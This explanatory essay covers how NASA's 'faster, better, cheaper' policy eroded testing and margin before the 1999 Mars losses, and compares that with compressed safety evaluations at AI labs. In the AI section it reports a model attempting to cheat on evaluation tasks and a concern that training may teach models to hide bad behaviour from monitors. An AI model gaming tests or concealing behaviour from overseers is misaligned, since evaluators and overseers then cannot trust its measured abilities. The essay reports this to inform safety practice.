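# NASA's faster, better, cheaper era: how cost and schedule pressure weakened assurance, and the lessons for AI labs

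## NASA's faster, better, cheaper policy and the 1998 Mars missions

"Faster, better, cheaper" (FBC) was NASA's 1990s policy of flying more and smaller space missions on short schedules and capped budgets. Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA from 1992 to 2001, promoted it as a way to keep exploring while money was short. Under this policy, NASA landed Mars Pathfinder in 1997, which excited the public. Then, between September and December 1999, it lost two Mars spacecraft and two small probes. Investigators concluded that tight budgets and fixed deadlines had reduced the testing, review and staffing that normally catch engineers' mistakes. Companies that build advanced AI also have to decide how much checking is enough before a release, and the detailed public record of NASA's losses shows how such decisions can go wrong.

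### Why spaceflight depends on assurance

Assurance is the work that gives people grounds for believing that a system will do what it should. It includes testing, review, analysis and tracking known problems. Because this work adds no parts, skipping a test leaves a spacecraft looking just as finished and lets engineers deliver it sooner and for less money. Any harm from skipping the test appears later, and only if the test would have found a problem.

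After the 1999 losses, a team led by Thomas Young, a retired Lockheed Martin executive, reviewed six recent missions. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) presented the team's findings and called spaceflight a "one strike and you are out" activity. One mistake can end a mission even if the spacecraft performs thousands of other functions correctly, because few errors in deep space leave time for a repair. The team believed that oversight, testing and independent analysis prevent such mistakes.

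The Young team's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (NASA, 2000) treats errors as inevitable in complex space systems, which is why a project needs checks that can find and correct them in time. The board that investigated the first of the losses similarly wrote, in a report on project management that NASA (2000) published the day before the Young team reported, that mistakes occur in all spacecraft projects and that a sound project has processes that catch them early enough. Investigators who start from this premise look mainly for the check that should have stopped an error, rather than for the person who made it.

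### Where the policy came from

By the early 1990s NASA's planetary missions had become rare and expensive. The agency approved Mars Observer in 1985 as the first of a cheap new series, with a budget of $212 million, but spent $813 million on it. Cassini, a Saturn mission then in preparation, was expected to cost $3.3 billion. Mars Observer launched in September 1992. On 21 August 1993, controllers permanently lost contact with it while preparing it to enter orbit around Mars. A board under Timothy Coffey of the Naval Research Laboratory examined 60 failure scenarios without any signal from the moment of the accident, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994). NASA had put all of the mission's instruments on one costly spacecraft, so it lost them all.

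Goldin had come to NASA from the aerospace company TRW in April 1992. The agency's budget left little room for more missions on Cassini's scale. It fell by about 5 percent between fiscal 1993 and 2000, according to Government Executive's *Faster and Cheaper, but Not Better* (2000). Another estimate is an 18 percent fall between 1992 and 1999. The two figures may differ because of inflation as well as the different years.

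On 28 May 1992, about two months into the job, Goldin spoke to the staff of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages most of NASA's planetary missions. He asked how they could do everything "better, faster, cheaper, without compromising safety". The Young team took "safety" to mean the success of the mission. Goldin also said that a project with twenty successes in twenty attempts was playing too safe, and that failure was acceptable where a project was pushing the frontiers of technology.

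Goldin named the idea and backed it as administrator, but others had started on it earlier. The Space Review traces the Discovery Program, NASA's line of low-cost planetary missions, to a 1989 committee meeting at which Stamatios Krimigis of the Applied Physics Laboratory described the success of small science missions in Earth orbit. Many in the field doubted at first that planetary missions could be cheap. Discovery's first cost cap was $150 million in 1992 dollars, excluding launch. Accounts differ on when FBC became policy. NASA dates it to 1992 in its own reports, while McCurdy, in *Faster, Better, Cheaper*, places its adoption after the loss of Mars Observer. Both may be right in a sense, since the speech came first and the loss then gave critics of large missions their best example.

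*NASA FBC Task Final Report* (Spear, 2000) lists Goldin's main directives: build smaller missions, fly advanced technology, and move responsibility from headquarters to NASA's field centres. Anthony Spear had managed Mars Pathfinder, and Goldin later asked him to study the policy. Smaller missions were meant to spread risk. If NASA flew ten small missions instead of one large one, a single failure would cost a tenth as much, engineers could apply what they learned to the next launch, and each team could try something bold.

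Goldin also moved work to private industry and reduced government oversight of it. As a result, NASA's role shifted from technical support towards administering contracts, according to an audit by the agency's Inspector General covered in Government Executive's *NASA urged to get serious about 'faster, better, cheaper'* (2001). Managers described their new relationship with contractors as "insight" rather than "oversight". In practice, NASA devoted far fewer resources to monitoring contractors' work, according to the board that investigated the first loss. The number of programmes and projects tripled over the same period.

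### Mars Pathfinder, the model mission

Mars Pathfinder launched on 4 December 1996 and landed on 4 July 1997. It began as an engineering demonstration of a new way to land, using airbags to cushion the impact, and later gained science instruments and a small rover, Sojourner. Scientists found rounded pebbles at the site that suggested running water in a warmer past, according to NASA's *1998 Mars Missions* (1998), the press kit for the launches that followed. The mission's website drew more than half a billion visits.

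One of Pathfinder's top-level formal requirements was to create a "new way of doing business" at NASA, according to the agency's magazine *ASK* (NASA, 2013). Headquarters also required public-outreach and technology-transfer programmes but funded neither, and the extra money for the rover did not cover the full cost of fitting it to the spacecraft. Spear responded by taking help from anyone who could offer it.

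The Young team called Pathfinder the first truly representative use of FBC on a Mars mission and the standard for later ones. Yet much of what the team credited for the success was traditional: an experienced manager over a young staff, stable requirements, adequate reserves and heavy use of outside experts. The airbag technology came from Sandia National Laboratories, and much of the expertise on atmospheric entry came from two other NASA centres. Pathfinder's cost and schedule were capped, but headquarters let the team adjust the mission's scope to fit the caps, a freedom that later projects lacked and that Spear regarded as essential. A manager who looked only at cost and schedule would have copied the caps without the freedom to adjust scope. Spear thought something like this happened with some of the next generation of missions, for which NASA "raised too high" the bar that Pathfinder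 had cleared.

### A policy without a written definition

NASA never gave its managers written guidance that distinguished FBC from mere haste. In early 2000, the Young team looked for an established definition, found none, and wrote its own. It found that project managers had developed their own definitions, some of which conflicted. Spear had encountered the same problem in workshops across the agency, where "everyone had his or her pet definition" and people argued over whether a project could have all three qualities or had to pick two. A year later, the Inspector General was still criticising the lack of written policy or guidance, as Nextgov's *Fine-tune 'faster, better, cheaper'* (2001) reported, and FBC was still missing from the agency's strategic goals.

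The gap mattered most for risk. Goldin had told people to take risks and said that failure was acceptable. Spear explained that Goldin meant this for hard missions with a large possible reward, and that "failing due to mistakes is not tolerable". The Young team also accepted the risk of flying new technology or pursuing valuable science, but rejected the risk of departing from sound engineering, such as by testing incompletely. These distinctions are useful, but Spear and Young wrote them down in 2000, so a manager who had to choose between a test and a deadline in 1996 had to go by the slogan and a budget cap.

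The late definitions also affect how much weight the reports' verdict on the policy deserves. The Young team concluded that FBC, "properly applied", was effective and should continue. But its definition of FBC included proven engineering practice, independent review and realistic testing. By that definition, a project that cut these had not applied FBC properly, so its failure could not count against the policy. The verdict may still be correct, but it is better evidence of what the team considered good practice than of whether the policy, as Goldin's managers encountered it, encouraged good practice.

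### Mars '98 and its spacecraft

Soon after losing Mars Observer, NASA set up the Mars Surveyor Program to send spacecraft to Mars at every launch opportunity. These opportunities come about every 26 months, when Earth and Mars line up suitably. JPL, a division of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), managed the programme for NASA. To save money, JPL used a single industrial partner, Lockheed Martin's Astronautics division in Denver, to build the spacecraft and help operate them over several years. The programme's first mission, Mars Global Surveyor, reached Mars in September 1997 and was a lasting success.

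In 1995 the programme office chose an orbiter and a lander for the next launch opportunity, and JPL put both under one project, Mars '98. Each was to weigh half as much as its 1996 counterpart, according to JPL's contract announcement, *Lockheed Martin Astronautics to Build Mars 98 Spacecraft*. The project had to deliver both spacecraft for roughly the development cost of Pathfinder alone.

In March 1996 the programme added a separate Mars Surveyor Operations Project to fly all the Surveyor spacecraft. The Mars '98 project designed, built and tested its two spacecraft, then handed them over at launch. Lockheed Martin engineers in Denver continued to run day-to-day operations under the new project, but the manager who had overseen development was not responsible for the spacecraft after launch. On Pathfinder and Mars Global Surveyor, one project manager had been responsible from the first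 plans to the end of operations.

Mars Climate Orbiter, launched on 11 December 1998, was meant to study the planet's weather for a Martian year or more and relay the lander's data to Earth. NASA lost it on 23 September 1999, when a navigation error that began with data in the wrong units sent it into the atmosphere instead of orbit.

Mars Polar Lander launched on 3 January 1999 for a 90-day mission near the Martian south pole. It was to dig into layered ground with a robotic arm and look for water ice and traces of past climates. It stopped transmitting as planned before its descent on 3 December 1999 and never resumed contact, most probably because its engines shut down before it reached the ground.

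Deep Space 2 consisted of two probes that travelled with the lander, each in a shell the size of a basketball. They belonged to New Millennium, a separate programme for trying out technology, and carried ten new technologies. They were to hit the ground at about 200 metres per second and bury their instruments up to a metre deep. Neither probe sent a signal after the descent of 3 December, and investigators could not identify a probable cause.

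FBC promised to spread risk across missions, but the risks of the 1998 Mars missions were less separate than their number suggests. The orbiter and lander shared a project, a contractor, a budget and an operations team, so a shortage of money or people in Mars '98 could weaken both at the same time. The probes could reach Mars only on the lander's carrier stage.

### The investigations

NASA and JPL produced several overlapping reports within six months of the first loss, and a plan of action by the end of 2000.

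| Investigation | Chair | Dates | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board (the Stephenson board) | Arthur Stephenson, director of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | Began 15 October 1999; reported 10 November 1999 and 13 March 2000 | Find the cause of the orbiter's loss; then draw lessons for NASA's projects in general |
| JPL Special Review Board (the Casani board) | John Casani of JPL | Began 16 December 1999; reported 22 March 2000 | Find possible root causes for the loss of Polar Lander and Deep Space 2, and actions to make later landings succeed |
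| Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (the Young team) | Thomas Young, retired from Lockheed Martin | Began 7 January 2000; reported 14 March 2000 | Compare three successful and three failed missions; examine relations among NASA, JPL, Caltech and industry |
| FBC Task | Anthony Spear, retired from JPL | Began July 1999; reported March 2000 | Define FBC, collect good practice and recommend rules |
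| NASA Integrated Action Team | Carolyn Griner, deputy director of Marshall | Began March 2000; reported 21 December 2000 | Turn the recommendations into one plan for the agency |

The Stephenson board finished its first report in under four weeks because Polar Lander was due to land on Mars 23 days later. In January 2000 NASA widened the board's charge, and its members went on to study other failed projects. The Casani board published its findings in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000). Spear's study was the only one commissioned before any of the losses; Goldin wanted a review of how the policy was going.

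Goldin took the reports as corrections to FBC. NASA (2000) quoted him in a press release as saying there was "no turning back" from the overall goal. The agency's chief engineer, assigned to combine the recommendations, formed Griner's team of 42 senior staff. In NASA's *Enhancing Mission Success* (2000), the team worked through 165 recommendations from the Stephenson, Young and Spear reports and from a separate review of the space shuttle. The team conceded that the agency had "not sufficiently articulated" how to apply FBC in real cases.

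The reports agree on a great deal, but some of the same people worked on several of them. Robert Sackheim, a propulsion specialist at Marshall, sat on the Stephenson and Casani boards and advised the Young team. Casani also advised the Young team, as did Peter Norvig, who sat on the Stephenson board as head of computational sciences at NASA's Ames Research Center and later became widely known for his work in AI. Many of the investigators also came from the organisations under examination, including eight of the Casani board's fifteen members, who were current or retired JPL staff. These investigators knew the hardware and the people, and they were blunt about JPL's failings. Still, the reports' agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent investigators would be.

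## Margin, and what gives way when cost, date and performance are fixed

The Young team and the Casani board traced much of the trouble in Mars '98 to a shortage of margin. Margin is spare money, time, mass or performance that a project holds back for problems it does not yet know about. If engineers expect a spacecraft to weigh 400 kilograms and choose a rocket that can carry 500, they have 100 kilograms to spare when a part turns out heavier than planned.

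Margin is valuable because something may go wrong. When a project runs smoothly, the reserve goes unspent and can look in hindsight like waste that managers should have cut. Actual waste, such as two teams filling in the same form, would not help even if something did go wrong. In its full report to NASA, the Young team tried to separate the two. It defined "faster" as removing inefficient or redundant steps, and ruled out arbitrary cuts to development time. The distinction is harder to apply in practice, because a manager deciding whether to drop a week of testing does not yet know whether that week would have found anything.

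Performance also has a margin, which is the distance between how a system should behave and the point at which it fails. The Casani board found in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the project had never fully measured this margin for the lander's final descent. Fuel moving between the tanks and small variations in engine thrust could each have reduced it.

### How a project runs out of options

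In its summary report to NASA, the Young team argued that deep-space missions need margin. The positions of the planets fix the launch date and therefore the schedule, the choice of rocket limits the spacecraft's weight, and the scientific instruments NASA selects by competition determine what the spacecraft must be able to do. On the missions the team studied, NASA had also fixed the cost, so only margin and risk could change. Managers can use margin to deal with problems as they arise, but once they have used it all, each new problem makes failure more likely.

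Suppose an engine turns out too heavy. A project with mass margin can accept the extra weight. A project without it could buy a larger rocket, remove an instrument, launch later or hire more engineers to lighten other parts, but each of these would change the cost, date or performance that NASA has fixed. The existing engineers therefore have to redesign the spacecraft in hours meant for other work, and testing and analysis are an obvious place to find those hours. The project can then report that it is meeting its cost, date and weight limits even though its chance of success has fallen.

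Mars '98 was in a worse position than a project with fixed cost, date and performance, because its scientific payload grew during development while its launch date and budget stayed the same. Deep Space 1, a technology mission launched in 1998, also had too little margin, but NASA could drop some of its requirements and delay its launch, and it succeeded.

### What Mars '98 had to spend

The Young team compared the development costs of the Mars missions in 1999 dollars, leaving out launch and operations. Mars Global Surveyor cost about $250 million, including the estimated value of the instruments and subsystems it inherited from Mars Observer. Pathfinder cost about $200 million, including $25 million for its rover. Mars '98 cost about $190 million and had to produce an orbiter, a lander and about three times as much science as Pathfinder.

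| Development cost (millions of 1999 dollars) | Pathfinder | Mars '98 (two spacecraft) |
|---|---|---|
| Project management | 11 | 5 |
| Mission engineering and preparation for operations | 10 | 6 |
| Flight system | 134 | 133 |
| Science and instruments | 14 | 37 |
| Rover | 25 | none |
| Other | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 196 | 188 |

Mars '98 spent more than twice as much as Pathfinder on science and instruments, but only $11 million on management, mission engineering and preparation for operations, compared with Pathfinder's $21 million. It also had twice as many spacecraft to manage and prepare for flight.

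The team estimated that Mars '98 was underfunded by at least 30 percent, even after allowing for the savings from developing and operating two spacecraft together. The project would have needed at least $245 million if the 30 percent is measured against its actual budget, or at least about $270 million if it is measured against the budget it needed. Two Pathfinders without rovers would have cost about $340 million, so the team was already assuming large savings. One earlier mission is a weak basis for pricing another, but Pathfinder was not a generous benchmark, because it had cost much less than the planetary missions before it.

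The shortfall arose partly because Lockheed Martin made what the team called an overly aggressive cost proposal. JPL and Lockheed Martin were also worried about losing business, and committed themselves to goals the money could not support. A low bid can help a contractor win work, but the customer may not discover what it left out until development is well under way.

The project adopted strict rules to stay within its budget. Engineers were to use existing designs and off-the-shelf parts wherever possible, to replace tests with analysis and computer models where these were adequate, and to resist any change that did not fix a known problem or clearly help the mission succeed. The Casani board considered this approach sound on the whole, but some of the savings added technical risk.

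The lander's descent engines are a good example. A throttle valve lets an engine vary its thrust smoothly, but the project would have had to pay to develop and qualify one. Instead, it used twelve small off-the-shelf engines, in three groups of four, and controlled the descent by firing them in pulses. This made the guidance software more complicated and raised new questions about how the pulses would affect the lander's stability. The board found that the project had not fully answered those questions through analysis and testing, so in effect it had saved money by accepting a risk that it could not easily measure.

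The lander also had little room for extra weight. Early in the project, the Mars programme chose a rocket that could send 565 kilograms to Mars, whereas Pathfinder's could send 950. At the preliminary design review, where a project presents its basic design before working out the details, the lander had a mass margin of 15 percent. The board thought a prudent margin at that stage was at least 25 percent. The difference is roughly 40 to 55 kilograms, depending on whether margin is calculated from the spacecraft's estimated weight or the rocket's capacity. Even the 15 percent was optimistic, because the project had yet to resolve significant demands on that margin.

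The programme and the project went ahead anyway. Engineers and managers then had to work intensively to remove and track mass, and the board concluded that this took effort away from reducing risk. The staff were already working long hours and had little time for both. Mass was also much easier to monitor than risk, because managers had figures showing whether the lander was getting light enough to launch, but no comparable figure for the problems that engineers were failing to look for.

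### Why nobody renegotiated

JPL could in principle have told NASA headquarters that the money would not cover the mission. The Young team concluded that a misunderstanding between the two organisations kept it from doing so. Headquarters gave JPL objectives, requirements and constraints, as it believed it should. JPL's managers took them as orders on cost, schedule, launch vehicle and performance, and believed that no cost increase was possible. They promoted the programme and tried to please their customer, when headquarters needed a careful account of the risks. Headquarters took JPL's enthusiasm as agreement that the plan was feasible.

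Each side could therefore believe that the other had accepted the plan. The team blamed part of the shortage of margin directly on this relationship. It also found that headquarters had no single office in charge of requirements for the Mars programme, so several sources gave JPL instructions, some of which conflicted.

JPL's relationship with Lockheed Martin had a related weakness. Their engineers worked well together day to day, but Lockheed Martin's senior managers did not formally tell JPL about risks or departures from accepted practice. Bad news could therefore be lost between the contractor and JPL, or between JPL and headquarters, before it reached the people who controlled the budget.

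The Young team wrote that JPL's managers perceived a ban on cost increases, which leaves open how firm the limit was. NASA relaxed the requirements for Deep Space 1, so it might also have agreed to a smaller Mars '98, although a science mission with a fixed launch opportunity had less room for such changes. A laboratory that says it cannot meet a cost cap may lose the project to someone who says they can, and fear of that would have discouraged JPL's managers from asking for changes even if headquarters had been willing to listen. The team therefore wanted projects to speak frankly about risk throughout development, senior managers to be receptive when they did, and contractors to have a formal duty to report risks to NASA and JPL.

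### Restoring margin

The investigators' remedies all involved keeping a reserve or changing at least one of the quantities that NASA had treated as fixed. The Young team wanted every mission to have adequate margin from the start. The Casani board recommended that projects establish their design margins, then track and verify them throughout development and operation.

Tracking margin would not have been enough for Polar Lander. Its managers knew at the design review that they had a mass margin of 15 percent, and they proceeded. A margin target protects a project only if missing it forces somebody to make a decision. The board drew a similar lesson, that programme managers should revisit earlier choices, such as the choice of rocket, when changes during development are pushing a project into unacceptable risk.

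The board also wanted tightly capped projects to have enough engineering expertise while the basic design was still open. It believed that Mars '98 had made some key decisions without enough engineering work, and that those decisions later took more effort than expected. If NASA does the engineering and estimates the cost before it sets a cap, it can base the cap on what the mission requires instead of putting engineers under pressure to produce an estimate that fits.

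Under the board's rule, a programme that added a requirement after a project had begun had to either fund it or remove other requirements. Cutting scope disappoints the scientists who lose an instrument or a measurement, but the loss is visible and NASA chooses it deliberately. If no combination of money, time and scope is acceptable, an agency can cancel the project. Graham Warwick reported in *Flight International* that NASA cancelled a lander planned for 2001 while it acted on the Young team's findings.

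Neither group wanted to go back to expensive missions with large reserves for everything. The Casani board warned against rejecting all of the lost missions' cost-saving methods, and preferred to keep and improve them.

### Time for testing at AI labs

Frontier AI labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have more freedom over their dates than NASA had. A lab that misses a planned release can release the model a week later, whereas a Mars mission that misses its launch window has to wait about 26 months. The pressure on a lab's date is commercial, because a rival may release a better model first. Many evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, can't start until training has produced something close to the final model. If training finishes late and the lab keeps its release date, there is less time for those evaluations.

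OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is an early example of this concern. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, the safety team had little time to test the model, and invitations to the launch had already gone out. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment work, left that month and said that the company's safety work had come second to products. Windows Central wrote that OpenAI seemed to dismiss such complaints.

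In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months of testing, but people testing the newer o3 had only days. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, called the shorter periods "reckless" and argued that more powerful models called for more caution.

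Testers found some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities only two months into testing, according to TechBriefly. The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding tests only on older and less capable models. In these tests, specialists train a model further on carefully chosen data to find out how much it could help someone make, for instance, a biological weapon. The tests need special datasets and outside experts, so they are among the first things a lab might cut when short of time.

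OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no common standard required the additional training, and said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

This disagreement is about whether OpenAI removed waste or margin. If automated tests find in three days what people used to find in three months, the company has become faster in the way the Young team approved of. Automation is less likely to help with capabilities nobody has thought to test for, because someone first has to notice them. OpenAI could check its claim by continuing to test some models for several months after the short evaluation ends and counting the serious problems the short evaluation missed.

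All of these press accounts rely on the same *Financial Times* report and its mostly anonymous sources. They may also exaggerate the change, since the six months for GPT-4 appear to cover all of its testing, while the "days" refer to the time that particular testers had with newer models. Published evaluations give firmer figures for one outside tester, METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own. METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February 2025. Its work on o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, took 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card from that April, which describes the company's tests of the two models. The Decoder gives three weeks for the evaluation of o3.

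These periods are longer than the shortest ones the *Financial Times* described, but METR still considered the time for o3 "relatively short", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR had tried the model only with simple supporting software and expected that more effort would have produced better performance. A hurried test is therefore likely to underestimate what a model can do. In a safety evaluation, underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating, because a lab may choose a model's safeguards based on its measured abilities.

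Accounts from 2026 give more detail on what testers could examine than on how long they had. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) had access to the final model, a version without its usual safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning. METR did not state how many days the evaluation took. It tried to estimate how long a software task could take a skilled person before the model's success rate fell to 50%. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable, but it judged from other test results and the general trend in AI that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research.

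The difficulty here came from the model's behaviour and the limits of the tests, so a longer deadline alone might not have solved it. More time could have helped METR write tasks that were harder to cheat on. But investigating some of METR's other concerns, such as whether training was teaching models to hide bad behaviour from OpenAI's monitors, required deep access to the company's internal systems, which evaluators do not usually get before a release.

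The release of GPT-5.6 also showed that a lab can move its release date. OpenAI had told the US government about its plans and, at the government's request, first gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). It expected to make the model generally available within weeks. NASA could not have delayed Mars '98 that long without risking the launch opportunity, so a lab that cuts testing to meet a date has a weaker excuse than NASA had. The lab still has reason to fear delay if its competitors do not wait.

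Outside testers have little power to insist on more time because they depend on the labs' voluntary cooperation, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported. They have longer to work if they start on an early version of a model, but the lab may change the model before releasing it. Waiting for the final version avoids this problem but leaves less time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) stated that, until recently, outsiders had often tested only the final version, shortly before release. A lab can give testers enough time with the final version only if it leaves a gap between the end of training and the release.

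Some AI risk assessments are now scheduled independently of model launches. METR carried out one set from February to March 2026 and another from August to October. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists these separately from its reports on individual models. Assessors who do not have to finish before a launch face less deadline pressure, although their findings may come too late to affect that launch.

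Requiring testing time by law would protect it more directly. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes a minimum waiting period that would begin at 10 days and might later rise to 90. A lab would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact model version, and its staff could then use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The auditor could make exceptions in an emergency. The rule would apply before internal use, so it would also cover models the public had not yet seen.

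The proposal would let the lab keep training the model during the wait, partly because a ban on training would encourage labs to set aside fewer versions for testing. Labs could also cut back on other work that the rule leaves open. A lab that had to wait 10 days could still assign too few people or too little computing power to the tests, much as Mars '98 met its launch date by doing less of the work that should have come first.

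## Testing the system as it will be used

A project can have plenty of time for testing and still miss a fatal fault if it tests the system in the wrong configuration. This probably happened to Mars Polar Lander. Before launch, engineers tested the lander's legs, its touchdown sensors and the software that read them, but never completed a valid test of all three working together as they would during a landing. NASA launched the Deep Space 2 probes even though the team knew that some of its most important tests were missing.

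### What "test as you fly" means

"Test as you fly" is the rule that engineers should test a system in the configuration and conditions in which they will use it. *The Test Like You Fly Process Guide* (White and Tilney, 2016), a manual for American space programmes, distinguishes between checking that a system meets its written requirements and checking that the system and its operators can carry out the mission. It notes that a number of missions met every requirement on the ground and then failed early in flight. A test can miss a flaw if its order or timing differs from the mission's, if it uses stand-in parts, or if engineers later repair the hardware or update the software.

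Repeating a test does not make it more realistic. In a standard acoustic test, for example, engineers expose a spacecraft to constant noise for 60 seconds. A real ascent can last up to an hour, with changing noise and sudden shocks as parts of the rocket separate. Engineers would not learn how the spacecraft responds to those shocks by repeating the standard test.

Some differences between a test and the mission are unavoidable, since nobody can reproduce a whole Mars landing on Earth. Engineers who follow the rule also need to know where each test differs from the mission and find another way to cover what the test leaves out.

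### How Mars Polar Lander probably crashed

Mars Polar Lander was to slow down first behind a heat shield, then under a parachute, and finally with its engines. At about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on the parachute, its three legs were to unfold. Each leg had a magnetic sensor that would signal when the foot touched the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of the first signal, because engines that kept firing could tip the lander over.

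The sensors also tended to give a false signal, lasting a few hundredths of a second at most, when the legs sprang open. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two contact readings in a row as a touchdown. The JPL Special Review Board's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the Casani board's report, sets out the full logic in a flow chart. In simplified form, it worked like this:

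```
At the start:
    touched_down = false
    sensor_good = true
    check_enabled = false

Every 10 milliseconds, for each leg:
    previous = current
    current = sensor reading        (true means contact)
    if previous and current are both true:
        touched_down = true
    if touched_down and sensor_good and check_enabled:
        stop the engines

Once, when the radar detects 40 metres:
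    if previous and current are both true:
        sensor_good = false
    check_enabled = true
```

This code is faulty because it never changes `touched_down` back to false. A false signal during leg deployment would have had no effect at the time, because the check was still off, but the software would have stored it.

| Moment | Sensor reading | touched_down | sensor_good | check_enabled | Result |
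|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | No contact | False | True | False | None |
| Legs unfold at about 1,500 m | Brief false contact | True | True | False | None yet |
| Descent towards 40 m | No contact | True | True | False | Engines start normally |
| Radar detects 40 m | No contact | True | True | True | Engines stop |

Engineers had included `sensor_good` to exclude a sensor stuck in the contact position. But by the time the lander reached 40 metres, the legs had been open for about a minute and the false signal had ended, so the sensor would have passed this check. Engineers corrected the fault for the lander planned for 2001 with one line that resets `touched_down` to false before each comparison.

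The length of a false signal affected whether it did harm. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could never cover two readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. Between those lengths, it depended on when the signal began. If the timing is random, a signal of *d* milliseconds has a chance of *d*/10 − 1 of covering two readings, which is one in five for a 12-millisecond signal and three in five for a 16-millisecond signal.

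After the loss, engineers unfolded the legs of the 2001 lander twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The three legs gave signals lasting 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test, and 16, 12 and 25 milliseconds in the second. A signal from one leg was enough to stop the engines, and each test produced one that was certain to do so.

The Casani board put the lander's speed at 40 metres at about 13 metres per second. Without thrust, the lander would have fallen freely under Martian gravity, which is about three-eighths of Earth's, or 3.7 metres per second squared. Ignoring drag from the thin air, its speed at the ground follows from v² = v₀² + 2gh:

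v² = 13² + (2 × 3.7 × 40) = 169 + 296 = 465, so v ≈ 21.6 metres per second.

This agrees with the 22 metres per second in the board's main account, although another passage in the report gives about 20. A normal landing would have been at 2.4 metres per second. Because energy rises with the square of speed, the lander would have hit the ground with about 80 times the normal energy.

According to CBS News, controllers could have sent the lander corrected software before it arrived if anyone had found the fault. Nobody had, even though a review team had considered a false touchdown signal shortly before the landing.

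No flight data confirm this explanation, because the lander sent no telemetry during its descent. Investigators do not know whether it reached the point at which its engines should have started. According to JPL's report, the board examined 33 possible failures of the lander and rated seven as plausible. The seven included the engine shutdown, a loss of control, a landing on ground too steep or rough to survive, and the parachute coming down on top of the lander.

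The board still had little doubt about the engine shutdown, because tests had shown that the false signals were real and usually lasted long enough to register as a touchdown. The Young team's summary report to NASA concluded that if the lander got as far as using its descent engines, they almost certainly stopped too early. The case is good evidence of a gap in testing even if something else destroyed the lander first, because the software would almost certainly have wrecked it by shutting down the engines at 40 metres.

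### How the fault got past the tests

The project's system requirements for the whole lander included a safeguard against false signals. The software was to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, but not use the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the ground, a height the project later changed to 40 metres. Starting early was meant to keep the computer's workload constant, because sudden changes in workload had caused problems on other missions.

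When engineers turned the system requirements into detailed software requirements, they included the instruction to read the sensors early but left out the ban on using those early readings. The original ban did not mention false signals, so the programmers could not have learned its purpose from the documents.

Engineers wrote tests to verify the stated software requirements, so they had no test for the missing one. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) notes that neither the software requirements nor any of the test plans called for a check that brief false signals would do no harm. The software could therefore pass every test of its written requirements and still be unable to land the spacecraft, which is the difference White and Tilney describe.

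Engineers had other chances to find the fault. On 16 June 1997 they tested a leg deployment and recorded a false signal, but did not recognise its importance. Two weeks later, a group read through the touchdown code line by line without considering the signal. The engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about it, did not attend.

The best chance came on 4 June 1998, when the legs of the assembled lander unfolded while the flight version of the touchdown software was running. This was close to the real landing sequence, but technicians had wired the sensors incorrectly because of an error in a drawing, so the software could not receive their signals. The technicians discovered the problem when they pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing and the software detected nothing. They corrected the wiring and repeated the push, which the software detected as a touchdown,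 but they did not repeat the leg deployment.

The second push showed that the sensors could detect a touchdown, but only another deployment could have shown whether they would also signal one falsely. The Casani board thought that repeating the deployment might have exposed the fault.

A different test gave the engineers unwarranted confidence. They simulated a sensor permanently stuck in the contact position, and the software correctly ignored it and used the other sensors. They did not simulate a sensor that signalled contact briefly and then returned to normal. An engineer eventually did this by accident during a test on the 2001 lander, when they pressed the button for simulating touchdown too early and then released it. The software later shut down the engines before the simulated landing, and the investigation uncovered the fault.

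The board found another fault in software that would have run after the landing. If the lander's radio receiver failed, this software was supposed to switch to a backup after a set time without commands from Earth. But after landing, it would start counting that time only once it had received a command, which was impossible with a failed receiver. Engineers had run several tests that continued from the descent into the landed phase, but in each one they sent the lander commands after it had landed to set up the simulated failure. Those commands started the count, so the tests did not reveal the fault. The fault probably did not cause the loss, because the board thought a receiver failure unlikely and a separate sequence of stored commands would have switched receivers in some cases.

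### Models in place of tests

The Casani board accepted Mars '98's use of analysis and computer models in place of some tests, but found that the project had relied on some models that nobody had thoroughly checked against measurements. These included models of how radar signals would reflect from Martian terrain and how the pulsing engines would affect control of the lander.

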